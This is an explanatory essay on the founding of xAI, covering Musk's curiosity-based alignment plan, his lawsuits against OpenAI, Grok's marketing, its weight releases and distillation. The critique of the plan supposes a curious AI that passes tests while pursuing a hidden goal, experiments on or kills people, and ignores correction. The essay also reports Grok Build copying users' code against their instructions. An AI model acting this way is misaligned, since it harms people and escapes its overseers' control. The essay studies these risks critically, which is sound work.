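xAI announced itself publicly on 12 July with a website. Its stated aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe", and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was an outside safety adviser. Two days later, Musk and his staff held a live audio event on Twitter. Musk said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, 2023). He also said it would sell to consumers and businesses, and he expected AGI by 2029 (The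 Decoder, *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out*, 2023). Kyle Kosic, who had come from OpenAI, thought the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities".

At the 2026 trial, Musk described xAI as "technically a competitor" but "much, much smaller than OpenAI", according to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*. His lawyers were then defending him against the accusation that he had sued to help his own company, so his statements from 2023, when he was trying to attract staff and customers, are a better guide to what he meant xAI to be.

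### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

Musk had a theory of how xAI would make AI safe. He put it to Carlson in April and at greater length around the July launch, in remarks that Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI much smarter than people is coming. Musk would pause it if he could, but he doesn't think that is realistic.
2. Programming morality into such an AI is a mistake. Somebody has to decide whose morality to use, and an AI that has learned what good behavior is has also learned what its opposite is, so a small fault could flip it from one to the other.
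3. It is better to make the AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible, so that it wants to understand the universe.
4. A curious AI will find humanity interesting, since a planet with people on it is "vastly more interesting than Mars".
5. It will therefore want to keep humanity in existence, much as people respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them.

Musk was cautious in his claims for this approach. He told Carlson that it "might be the best path to safety" and that a curious AI was "unlikely" to annihilate people (Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). In July he called it the best thing he could come up with.

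Musk's argument starts from the premise Altman used in 2015 to persuade him to help start OpenAI, that people can't slow AI down. If they can, both arguments fail. In March 2023 Musk signed a letter based on the assumption that labs could stop for six months, but by July he considered a pause unrealistic. He may have changed his mind when the labs ignored the letter, but he had founded xAI before he signed it.

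The second step, a reason to avoid moral training, is partly persuasive. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI risk, shares Musk's discomfort with building one culture's values into a powerful AI. But the worry about flipping doesn't favor curiosity. If training an AI toward a goal makes the opposite goal easy to reach, a curious AI could flip into one that prefers boring moon rocks to people.

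The argument's weakest step is from an AI being interested in humans to it protecting them. Scientists are very interested in fruit flies, but the flies don't benefit. The blog describes researchers who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then went back to measuring how long rats swim before they drown. A curious AI might find human suffering as informative as human happiness, and make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to work out the general principles, then run simulations instead. Or it might get bored and replace people with a new creature it knows less about.

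Chimpanzees are a poor example for Musk to choose. People find them fascinating and have not wiped them out, but people have also cut down their forests, kept them in zoos and experimented on them, and the species is endangered.

The best reply is that Musk claimed only that a curious AI would be unlikely to annihilate humanity, and curiosity does give it a reason not to. Destroying something complicated and unique permanently destroys whatever you could still have learned from it. A living civilization keeps producing new facts, and a simulation of it would only be as good as the theory behind it. So an AI that valued knowledge and was unsure what it might later want to know would have reason to leave humanity alone.

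This reply works best early on, when the AI still has a lot to learn about people. It gets weaker as the AI learns more, and it never gives the AI a reason to keep eight billion people when a small sample would do. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that happy, healthy, free people use up resources, and that an AI that cared about truth above all else could get more truth by using those resources for something else. Musk also said he wanted an age of plenty, but the argument gives no reason to expect one, even if the AI's curiosity might keep people alive for a while.

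Even if curiosity would protect people, developers would still need to produce it reliably, and current methods don't let them choose an AI's goal directly. These methods reward some behavior and discourage other behavior, and the AI ends up with one of the many goals that fit the rewards equally well. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by finding lost Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and the easiest way to be certain of that is to empty the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people from having children because children would complicate what it is trying to understand.

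*Maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that people are not equally curious about all truths. Most care far more about gossip than about the number of valence electrons in carbon, because their curiosity depends on their values. To make an AI curious in the way people are, a developer would have to reconcile many people's preferences, turn them into a training objective and make sure the AI adopted it. Teaching an AI to be good involves the same problems, which Musk hoped to avoid.

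Musk's defenders have two decent answers. First, every lab faces this problem, as Astral Codex Ten concedes, so it is no reason to prefer OpenAI's approach to his. Second, truth is often easier to check than goodness. Developers can compare a prediction with an experiment's result or test whether a program runs, so they can reward accuracy without first settling whose morality is correct.

The second answer is a good reason to train AI to be accurate, but it doesn't show that an accurate AI would care about truth for its own sake, as Musk's argument requires. An AI could give correct answers because they earn rewards, while wanting something else. Yudkowsky and Soares think xAI has already illustrated this difficulty. In 2025 its developers told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could back them up, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". This is good evidence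 that developers can't reliably get the behavior they ask for. It is weaker evidence about a future AI with curiosity as its deepest goal, since nobody had shown that Grok had such a goal.

The two problems also make each other worse. The owner of an obedient AI can order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it starts vivisecting people, but an AI whose own highest goal is curiosity has no reason to obey. Musk could reply that an obedient AI leaves somebody giving the orders, and that this is the "AGI dictatorship" he had helped found OpenAI to prevent. That worry is fair, but he would still be picking the AI's goal himself, and he could not correct it if he picked badly.

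### Which of Musk's reasons depended on OpenAI

Musk said he was founding xAI to make AI safe. In March 2023 he told Isaacson that he needed "to focus on making AI safe" and said, "That's why I'm starting an AI company." He agreed that Isaacson could print the conversation, so it is weaker evidence than a private email would be. OpenAI's lawyers dispute his sincerity and said he had called its safety staff "jackasses". Musk said he might have used the word about an employee. He had feared AI since before OpenAI was founded, so he could have had this motive even if OpenAI had never existed.

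It also makes xAI a safety-motivated lab, at least at its founding, though its plan for carrying out its safety ideals was poor. xAI is therefore not an example of what AI companies look like without such ideals.

Musk's grievance could not have existed without OpenAI. Besides the "bait and switch" text, the evidence for it includes Isaacson's judgment that Musk was "resentful" at having founded and funded OpenAI and then been left out. Webull's *Elon Musk's Biographer Explains How Sam Altman Triggered Elon's 'Demon Mode'* reports that Isaacson later said Musk's face went into "demon mode" whenever he talked about being betrayed by Altman. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not started another nonprofit in the eight years since he left. Musk said he thought he had started one, but "they stole it" (Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026)). The grievance would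 explain why he distrusted OpenAI, but not why xAI was a for-profit when he could have set up another charity with stricter rules.

Musk feared Google before OpenAI existed. By 2013 he was arguing with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI, he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", meaning the head of Google's DeepMind, in an email indexed by The Tech Emails Files. Without OpenAI this fear would probably have been stronger, since Google would have had one fewer serious rival. But the fear doesn't explain well why he founded xAI when he did, because he had worried about Google for ten years, and by early 2023 Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

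Musk's objection to "politically correct" models became prominent only after ChatGPT appeared. It depended on there being a popular chatbot whose makers filtered its answers, and OpenAI released the first. A filtered chatbot from another company would probably have annoyed him just as much. Isaacson writes that Musk was especially worried about political indoctrination from Microsoft and Google, and filters were common among chatbots. OpenAI admitted that its models could pick up biases from their training text, but said it had not tried to sway them.

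Musk also had commercial reasons to found xAI. He called Twitter's data "a monetization opportunity", and two of his team's three goals were to build ordinary products. He told Isaacson that he didn't need to be richer, which is true, but he has built large companies anyway. ChatGPT had already shown that people wanted chatbots. Another lab could have shown this without OpenAI, perhaps years later.

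OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk's motive was control. "What he cares about is Elon Musk being on top," William Savitt said in his opening statement, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. Musk's demands in 2017 support this, and so does his decision to run xAI himself when he already ran several companies. He could have wanted control even if OpenAI had never existed, although he may have learned from its refusal of those demands to start with a company of his own. This motive explains the kind of company he founded better than it explains when he founded it. It is also hard to reconcile with his plan for an AI that would follow its own curiosity and take orders from nobody, unless he never expected to carry out the plan.

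The evidence supports "founded largely in opposition to OpenAI" as a description of why Musk acted when he did and what he chose to build first. He had feared Google for about a decade and wanted control of an AI company for more than five years, but he didn't register xAI until 99 days after the release of ChatGPT. Before he sued OpenAI, he said publicly that xAI was competing with it, recruited from it and set out to match its products. The phrase describes his motives as a whole less accurately, because his fear of AI, his fear of Google and his wish for control didn't depend on OpenAI. He also never ranked his reasons, so we can't measure how large a part opposition to OpenAI played. OpenAI's stronger claim, that he made it his project to destroy the company, is an inference from his later conduct, and he doesn't state that aim in any of his published messages from these months.

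## What did the lawsuits establish?

Musk and his companies have sued OpenAI over three things. The main case, about OpenAI's founding purpose, ended in May 2026, when a jury and then a judge found that Musk had sued too late. Neither decided whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose. In June 2026 another judge threw out a case about trade secrets, and a third case, about competition, was still open that September. The courts therefore decided almost nothing about why Musk founded xAI. But the litigation brought out most of the documents and testimony on the subject, and some of what Musk did while suing is also evidence.

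### A donor's complaint and a competitor's complaint

Musk first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, in a California state court. By OpenAI's account, he argued that its certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange with Altman and a blog post together made a binding contract, the "Founding Agreement". This contract supposedly required OpenAI to publish its latest technology and not to license it to Microsoft. That would have been hard to prove, because the certificate promised open source only "when applicable" and Musk had agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it advanced.

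OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Less than a day before the June hearing, Musk's lawyers told OpenAI that he was withdrawing the suit, without giving a reason.

He sued again on 5 August, in federal court, with new lawyers. He now alleged that Altman and Brockman had exploited his fears about AI to get him to fund a charity, and had then built a business that enriched them and Microsoft. In November he expanded the suit to 26 claims, including fraud, false advertising and racketeering, and made Microsoft a defendant. He also added xAI as a plaintiff, as Fortune (2025) reported, so the case was now a competitor's complaint as well as a donor's.

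The two complaints appear side by side in the preliminary injunction that Musk, Zilis and xAI requested that month, an order that would have restrained OpenAI until the trial was over. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it on 4 March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) deals with four requests:

1. Stop OpenAI and Microsoft from telling investors not to fund competitors such as xAI. xAI relied on three news articles, which the judge treated as hearsay, and admitted that it could not get one investor to confirm the story in a sworn statement. It had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.
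2. Stop OpenAI and Microsoft from sharing directors. Reid Hoffman, who had sat on both boards, and a Microsoft employee who had observed OpenAI's board meetings had both left OpenAI's board before Musk made this claim.
3. Stop OpenAI from turning its nonprofit into a for-profit or transferring the nonprofit's important assets.
4. Stop OpenAI from doing business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Musk and Zilis were no longer members of the nonprofit, so they had no right to bring this claim.

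Only the third request came close to succeeding. It depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. No contract or gift document set out any terms, so Musk offered emails and social media posts. Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought his money on those terms. But she had also seen evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, and she thought his chance of winning was a "toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction.

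The result was partly favorable to Musk. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that the public suffers serious harm when a charity uses tax-subsidized money to become a business, and she offered him an early trial on this claim alone.

### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing on the injunction and before the judge had ruled, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for all the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI and a group of investors, several of whom already had money in Musk's other companies. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

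OpenAI calls the bid a sham. The letter included no evidence that the buyers had the money. According to the letter, they had based the price on OpenAI's financial "projections", which OpenAI had never given them. One of the backers, the fund manager Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. He also suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI and see its private information. OpenAI thinks the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. SpaceX has taken names from Banks's books for the floating platforms where its rockets land.

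Musk's bid is easier to defend than OpenAI allows, because it could have been a serious bargaining move even if he never expected to buy anything. OpenAI was planning for the nonprofit to exchange its rights in the business for shares, so someone had to value those rights, and an outside offer makes it harder to undervalue them. Musk's lawyers also said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, according to an Axios report cited in OpenAI's filing.

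Even so, the bid fits badly with Musk's position in court. He was asking a judge to stop OpenAI from transferring a charity's assets while offering to buy those assets for a group that included his for-profit company. When OpenAI pointed this out, Musk's lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant". Gonzalez Rogers did not need to settle the point, but she wrote that the offer undermined his claim that a transfer would cause irreparable harm.

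### OpenAI's counterclaims, and Musk's supporters

OpenAI countersued Musk on 9 April 2025, accusing him of a campaign of harassment meant to remove a competitor to xAI. It asked for damages and an order making him stop. Much of its account was already public, but OpenAI also alleged that in the spring of 2023, a few weeks after Musk had quietly registered xAI, his personal lawyer demanded access to its confidential documents. According to OpenAI, the lawyer presented the demand as the concern of a former donor and director and did not mention xAI. When OpenAI tried to restrict how Musk could use the information, the lawyer warned that it would "regret this conversation". If this is accurate, it is more serious than Musk's silence about xAI when he signed the pause letter, because he could have obtained a competitor's secrets.

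In August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims, and in the same order she permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for racketeering (Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025)). Both rulings favored OpenAI, but at that stage a judge decides only whether there would be a case if the allegations were true. The jury in 2026 did not answer any questions about the counterclaims, and their status since the trial is unclear.

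In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees also backed Musk, submitting a brief through Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig that argued the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity", saying he had lied to staff about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticizing OpenAI.

The brief helps correct OpenAI's account, which quickly concludes from Musk's motives that his case had no merit. OpenAI could have broken its promises to the public even if Musk sued only to help xAI, and the former employees could be right about OpenAI without knowing why he sued. California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state, declined to join Musk's lawsuit that same month.

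### The restructuring

OpenAI had a practical argument for changing its structure. Since 2019 it had raised money through a company that capped investors' returns and left the rest to the nonprofit, while its large competitors all offered ordinary shares. In recent funding rounds, investors had insisted on the right to withhold money, or get it back with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. Its costs were also rising fast. Training GPT-4 had taken 67 times as much computing power as training GPT-3.

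OpenAI also named xAI among the competitors whose spending had made its need for money more urgent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the change as necessary. But if its account was true, xAI, which Musk founded in opposition to OpenAI, helped push OpenAI toward the structure he was suing to prevent.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan for a company independent of the nonprofit's board. Four days earlier, Gonzalez Rogers had allowed Musk's claims of fraud and unjust enrichment to proceed. The lawsuit may have contributed to OpenAI's decision, but state officials and other critics were also pressing the company, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each mattered. Musk's lawyer said the case would continue.

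When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, the nonprofit received 26% of the new company's shares and Microsoft received 27%.

Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old limits added up to $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received nothing until profits passed that amount. If total profits came to $100 billion, it would have received nothing under the old rules but would get $26 billion from its new stake. At about $135 billion, the two arrangements pay the same. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $900 billion under the old rules, but its new stake would pay $260 billion. Whatever the limit, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if AI is as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected. Musk's side had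 a reasonable complaint about that, and the trial did not resolve it.

### The trial

By then Musk's case was shrinking. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent four claims to trial: fraud, constructive fraud (which doesn't require an intention to deceive), unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. She also narrowed the case against Microsoft, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Part of her reasoning concerned Brockman's 2017 diary, where he had written that "making the money for us sounds great and all" (The Republic). On the Friday before jury selection, she granted Musk's request to drop both fraud claims, which left two of the 26 claims (Fortune, 2026).

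Musk dropped the fraud claims, saying he wanted to "streamline" the case. This meant the jury would not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had deceived him in 2017, the part of his story that bears most directly on why he fell out with them. The remaining claims were about what OpenAI had done with a charity's assets and who had profited.

Musk asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, undo the company's for-profit status and award damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the sum at $150 billion, and The Decoder (2026) at $134 billion. Three weeks before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him. This counts against the idea that he was suing to get richer, but less strongly against the idea that he was suing to help xAI, since losing its chief executive and more than $100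 billion would weaken OpenAI as a competitor wherever the money went.

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared vision of a nonprofit working for the good of humanity. Altman's side replied that Musk was trying to hamper OpenAI to benefit his own AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

Musk testified over three days that the others had stolen his charity. OpenAI's lawyers used his cross-examination to show how much xAI stood to gain, and got him to concede that xAI had partly trained Grok on OpenAI's models. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. This hurts Musk's case less than it may seem, because he had complained to Altman in 2022, in his "bait and switch" text.

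The jury heard little about whether either company's approach to AI was safe. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could testify about, Gonzalez Rogers said that existential risk, the danger of AI destroying humanity, was outside the scope of the trial.

### What the jury and judge decided

On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, which Fortune (2026) gives as three years. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury's role was only advisory. In American law, a judge decides claims like these two, which ask the court to put right an unfairness, and may ask a jury for advice. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims (DW).

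A deadline of this kind generally runs from when a person knew, or should have known, about the wrong. Musk sued in 2024, so it mattered what he could have known by about 2021. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. According to OpenAI, Musk knew beforehand, turned down an offer of shares, and asked Altman to make clear that he had "no financial interest" in it. Musk's testimony that he had begun to suspect a swindle in 2017 can't have helped his case either.

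The Decoder reported that the verdict form covered only timing, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk was right when he posted that neither judge nor jury ruled on the merits, but wrong to treat this as confirming the rest of his case. In the same post, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. OpenAI won and owes Musk nothing on these claims, but the court did not clear it of the accusation.

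The finding is some evidence of motive. If Musk knew or should have known the essentials years before he sued, then a sudden discovery of wrongdoing is a poor explanation for the lawsuit's timing, and OpenAI's success and the founding of xAI are better ones. I would not infer too much from this, because "should have known" is weaker than "knew", and a donor might tolerate a small for-profit arm in 2019 but object when Microsoft offers it $10 billion.

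Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf. The decision was legally hers, but her earlier rulings don't suggest that she wanted him to lose. She had offered him an early trial and later refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial.

Musk also said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, thought such appeals were very rarely possible because a deadline is "usually a clear rule" (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*). Even a successful appeal would only give Musk another chance to prove that OpenAI had done something wrong.

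### Trade secrets and the iPhone

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had taken source code and other secrets by hiring its employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. The second version concentrated on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted the secrets of Grok 4 because it knew that its own next update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning.

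Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, and did not allow xAI to try again. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential or knew that he might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired any xAI secrets. The ruling doesn't settle whether Li took anything, which is the subject of a separate xAI lawsuit against him. He denies wrongdoing (Claims Journal).

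OpenAI called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing campaign of harassment". xAI lost twice before trial, which suggests a weak case, but companies often sue when they lose engineers to a competitor, and xAI could have done so without any grudge.

The remaining case is about Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. X and xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). In September 2026 they settled with Apple but continued the case against OpenAI (Katz, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). OpenAI made an emergency request to see the settlement terms, which it thought might undermine the claims against it (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The Texas court refused, finding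 that the settlement was irrelevant to those claims (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

xAI settled with Apple but continued its case against OpenAI. That does not establish hostility to OpenAI, because nobody outside the case knows what Apple agreed to, and xAI had a commercial reason to keep suing its direct competitor in chatbots.

### How much the evidence is worth

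Private documents from the time are the best evidence of motive, because they predate the lawsuits. Musk's 2017 plan for the board is better evidence that he wanted control than anything Altman said about it nine years later. Brockman's diary is similarly good evidence that Brockman wanted money. Their main weakness is coverage. The two sides had far more to fight over in 2017 than in March 2023, so the public knows a great deal about why Musk and his co-founders fell out but has only a few texts from the months when he was setting up xAI.

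Sworn testimony comes next. Lying under oath is a crime, but the witnesses were describing events from years before, with billions of dollars at stake. Their testimony is most convincing where it hurt them, as when Musk admitted using OpenAI's models. In a sworn statement, Altman denied telling anyone that they could invest in OpenAI only if they stayed away from competitors such as xAI. That denial deserves less trust than his admission, in the same statement, that some investors would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they took an active stake in a competitor.

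The rulings settle only the questions the courts decided, and no court here decided why anyone acted. The background facts in a ruling can also be wrong, especially early in a case. In her March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers called the $44 million figure for Musk's donations "undisputed", though it was too high. She also attributed his "final straw" email to annoyance at moves toward a profit motive, when he was answering a refusal to give him control.

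The lawyers' arguments are the weakest evidence. Musk's side told the court that he had started xAI to carry out his "longstanding commitments to open-source AI", yet open source was not among the three goals he gave his team in April 2023. OpenAI's counterclaims put the rejection of Musk's bid in the wrong year and describe xAI as a public benefit corporation, a status it had given up the year before. These mistakes are small, but anyone could have checked the facts, so they are a reason for caution about OpenAI's claims about Musk's private thoughts, which are much harder to check.

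Musk's actions during the litigation are better evidence of his motives than what either side's lawyers said. He made xAI a plaintiff, asked for an order protecting its access to investors, and included it among the bidders for OpenAI's assets. He may have cared about the charity, but by late 2024 he was also using the case to pursue xAI's interests.

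## How does xAI oppose other labs, and what does it take from them?

xAI has always presented Grok as an answer to other companies' chatbots, above all ChatGPT. It also depends on those companies. It trained Grok partly on OpenAI's models, offers programmers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and rents data centers to Anthropic and Google.

### Selling Grok against ChatGPT

xAI released the first Grok to a small group of paying X subscribers in November 2023, after what it described as two months of training. It promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Musk posted that Grok was "based & loves sarcasm" (Fortune, 2023). "Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who minds. Grok could also read posts on X in real time.

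xAI's access to posts on X was an advantage because Musk owned the network and could charge competitors for them. The promise that Grok would refuse fewer questions set it apart only because ChatGPT and other chatbots refused many.

Grok's politics were harder to control. Within weeks of the launch, users found that it gave liberal answers much like ChatGPT's. Musk blamed its internet training text, which he said was "overrun with woke nonsense". His explanation is plausible, since the large labs train on much of the same text. If he is right, a lab that wants its chatbot to have different politics has to add them after training on that text. xAI kept trying, and in July 2025 it changed Grok to fix answers that Musk found too liberal. Days later, the chatbot praised Hitler.

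xAI measured its progress against OpenAI as well. At the launch it said that Grok beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but not GPT-4. In February 2025 it published a chart in which Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high at mathematics, and an OpenAI employee objected. xAI had let Grok try each problem 64 times and counted its most frequent answer, but had shown OpenAI's model without this help. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of its tries, and its wrong answers are nearly all different. With one try it scores 40% on average, but its most frequent answer out of 64 will almost always be right. So nobody could use the chart to work out which model was better.

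xAI's products followed OpenAI's too. Grok 3 came with DeepSearch, a research tool that competed with ChatGPT's Deep Research. In August 2025, xAI briefly gave everyone unlimited use of Grok 4 to compete with the new GPT-5. By July 2026, though, Musk was comparing his models with Anthropic's, including its Opus models. He called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class" but faster and cheaper.

### How open is Grok?

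Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, partly for keeping its technology closed. xAI had not opened Grok yet either. Eleven days later Musk announced that xAI would do so, and on 17 March it published the weights of Grok-1, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. xAI released them under the Apache 2.0 license, which let anyone with enough hardware run Grok-1, change it or build a business on it. xAI also published the model's design, but not the text it had learned from.

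The timing suggests that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI influenced the decision to release Grok-1's weights. He could hardly accuse OpenAI of being closed while his own company was just as closed. The release was still useful to researchers, who rarely got to examine a model that large (314 billion weights). But xAI gave up little by releasing it, because Grok-1 was well behind GPT-4 and xAI announced its successor, Grok-1.5, less than two weeks later.

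xAI has been less generous with its better models. It never released the weights of Grok-1.5. Grok 2 came out in August 2024, but xAI waited a year to publish its weights, by which time customers were using Grok 4. It also replaced the Apache license with one of its own, which restricts commercial use. Musk then said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, or around February 2026. In December 2026 the Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were still proprietary.

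OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, less than three weeks before xAI published those of Grok 2. OpenAI used the Apache license, which is more permissive than the license xAI used for Grok 2. Neither company released the weights of its best model. xAI has become less open over time, much as Musk agreed in 2016 that OpenAI should, but it has done so faster.

xAI did open one current product in 2026, after a scandal. On 14 July the researcher Tinh Dang reported that Grok Build, xAI's tool for writing software, was copying users' entire code collections to xAI's storage, including passwords and files that users had told it not to open. xAI turned this off the same day, Musk promised to delete the data, and two days later the company published the tool's source code. Outsiders could then check what the program did on their computers, which is a good use of openness,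 but publishing a tool's code doesn't open the model behind it.

### Musk on Google and Anthropic

Musk first feared that Google would control AGI, and later he also objected to its politics. In February 2024, when Google's image generator was putting people of implausible races into historical scenes, he wrote that this had exposed the company's "racist, anti-civilizational programming". He never broke with Google as he did with OpenAI. Google even invested in SpaceX in 2015, the year OpenAI began.

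He changed his mind about Anthropic more abruptly. In February 2026 he called its models misanthropic and evil. In May, when SpaceX agreed to rent it a data center, he said he had spent time with its senior staff and been impressed. He may have meant it, since people think better of a company after meeting those who run it. But he was praising a new customer a month before SpaceX sold shares to the public, so his praise is weak evidence about Anthropic.

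In August 2026, Musk was still calling OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman "untrustworthy" and accusing them of having stolen "an open source nonprofit". He has been hostile to Google and Anthropic too, but he has done business with both, and eventually with OpenAI.

### Training Grok on OpenAI's models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI Productivity's *Under Oath, Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI's Models to Train Grok* describes the basic method, which in practice goes roughly like this:

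1. A developer collects a large number of questions, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, usually through the paid service that lets other software use that model.
3. It saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, for example programs that don't run.
4. It trains its own model to give similar answers to similar questions.

The developer cheaply gets examples of good behavior that somebody else paid to produce, without ever seeing the stronger model's weights. If an expert earns $40 an hour and needs half an hour to write out a solution, a hundred thousand solutions would cost $2 million. If a model writes each one for two cents, they would cost $2,000.

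A model trained with distillation still has to learn language and general knowledge from a vast amount of text. It may also pick up mistakes from the model it copies, and it is hard to overtake a competitor by copying its answers alone.

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," and said xAI had "partly" done so, according to TechRound, which quotes reports by The New York Times and Reuters. He later added, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI."

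Validating a model differs from distilling another. A developer could validate Grok by asking ChatGPT to mark Grok's answers, without training Grok on ChatGPT's. If the developer then rewarded Grok for good marks, Grok would pick up some of ChatGPT's judgment, but less directly than through distillation. Musk may have been describing both practices, or using a milder word for distillation. In either case, he did not retract his earlier answer of "partly" to a question about distillation.

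His defense that everyone does it is hard to check, because labs seldom admit to it. If true, it would make xAI's conduct less unusual, but OpenAI's terms would still forbid customers from using its models to train competing ones. OpenAI says xAI's own terms are similar, so xAI apparently doesn't want others to do this to Grok.

Americans have also complained about distillation when Chinese companies do it. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, discusses Musk's testimony alongside the White House's accusation, made the same month, that China was running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The White House alleged the use of hidden accounts and an enormous number of questions, and Musk admitted to nothing like that. Still, it is hard to call distillation theft in one case and standard practice in the other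 if the only difference is the country.

Musk did not say which Grok models xAI had trained in this way, which OpenAI models it had used, how many answers it had collected, or how much they had improved Grok. xAI might have used a few thousand answers to teach an early Grok how to lay out a reply, which it could have done without OpenAI's answers, or millions of worked solutions to teach a later Grok to reason. Distillation can't fully explain Grok's abilities, since xAI also spent heavily on ordinary training. Musk said that Grok 3 took ten times as much computing power as Grok 2, and xAI trained it in a data center with about 200,000 GPUs.

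The question had already come up in December 2023, when Grok refused a user's request, saying it would violate OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said that the web was full of ChatGPT text and that xAI had picked some of it up by accident. This can happen, and it would mean that Grok had learned from OpenAI's model without anyone at xAI querying it. The testimony doesn't prove Babuschkin wrong, because xAI could have started distilling later, but his explanation would also have been convenient if xAI had already started.

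### The Cursor dispute

Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of AI. Its customers choose which company's model to use, so Cursor had to stay on good terms with several labs. In April 2026 SpaceX bought an option to either acquire Cursor for $60 billion later that year or pay $10 billion for their joint work. It chose to buy in June and completed the purchase on 14 August.

*SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a strong coding product to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. xAI and Cursor were already training a model together. They released it in July as Grok 4.5 and made it available to every Cursor customer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

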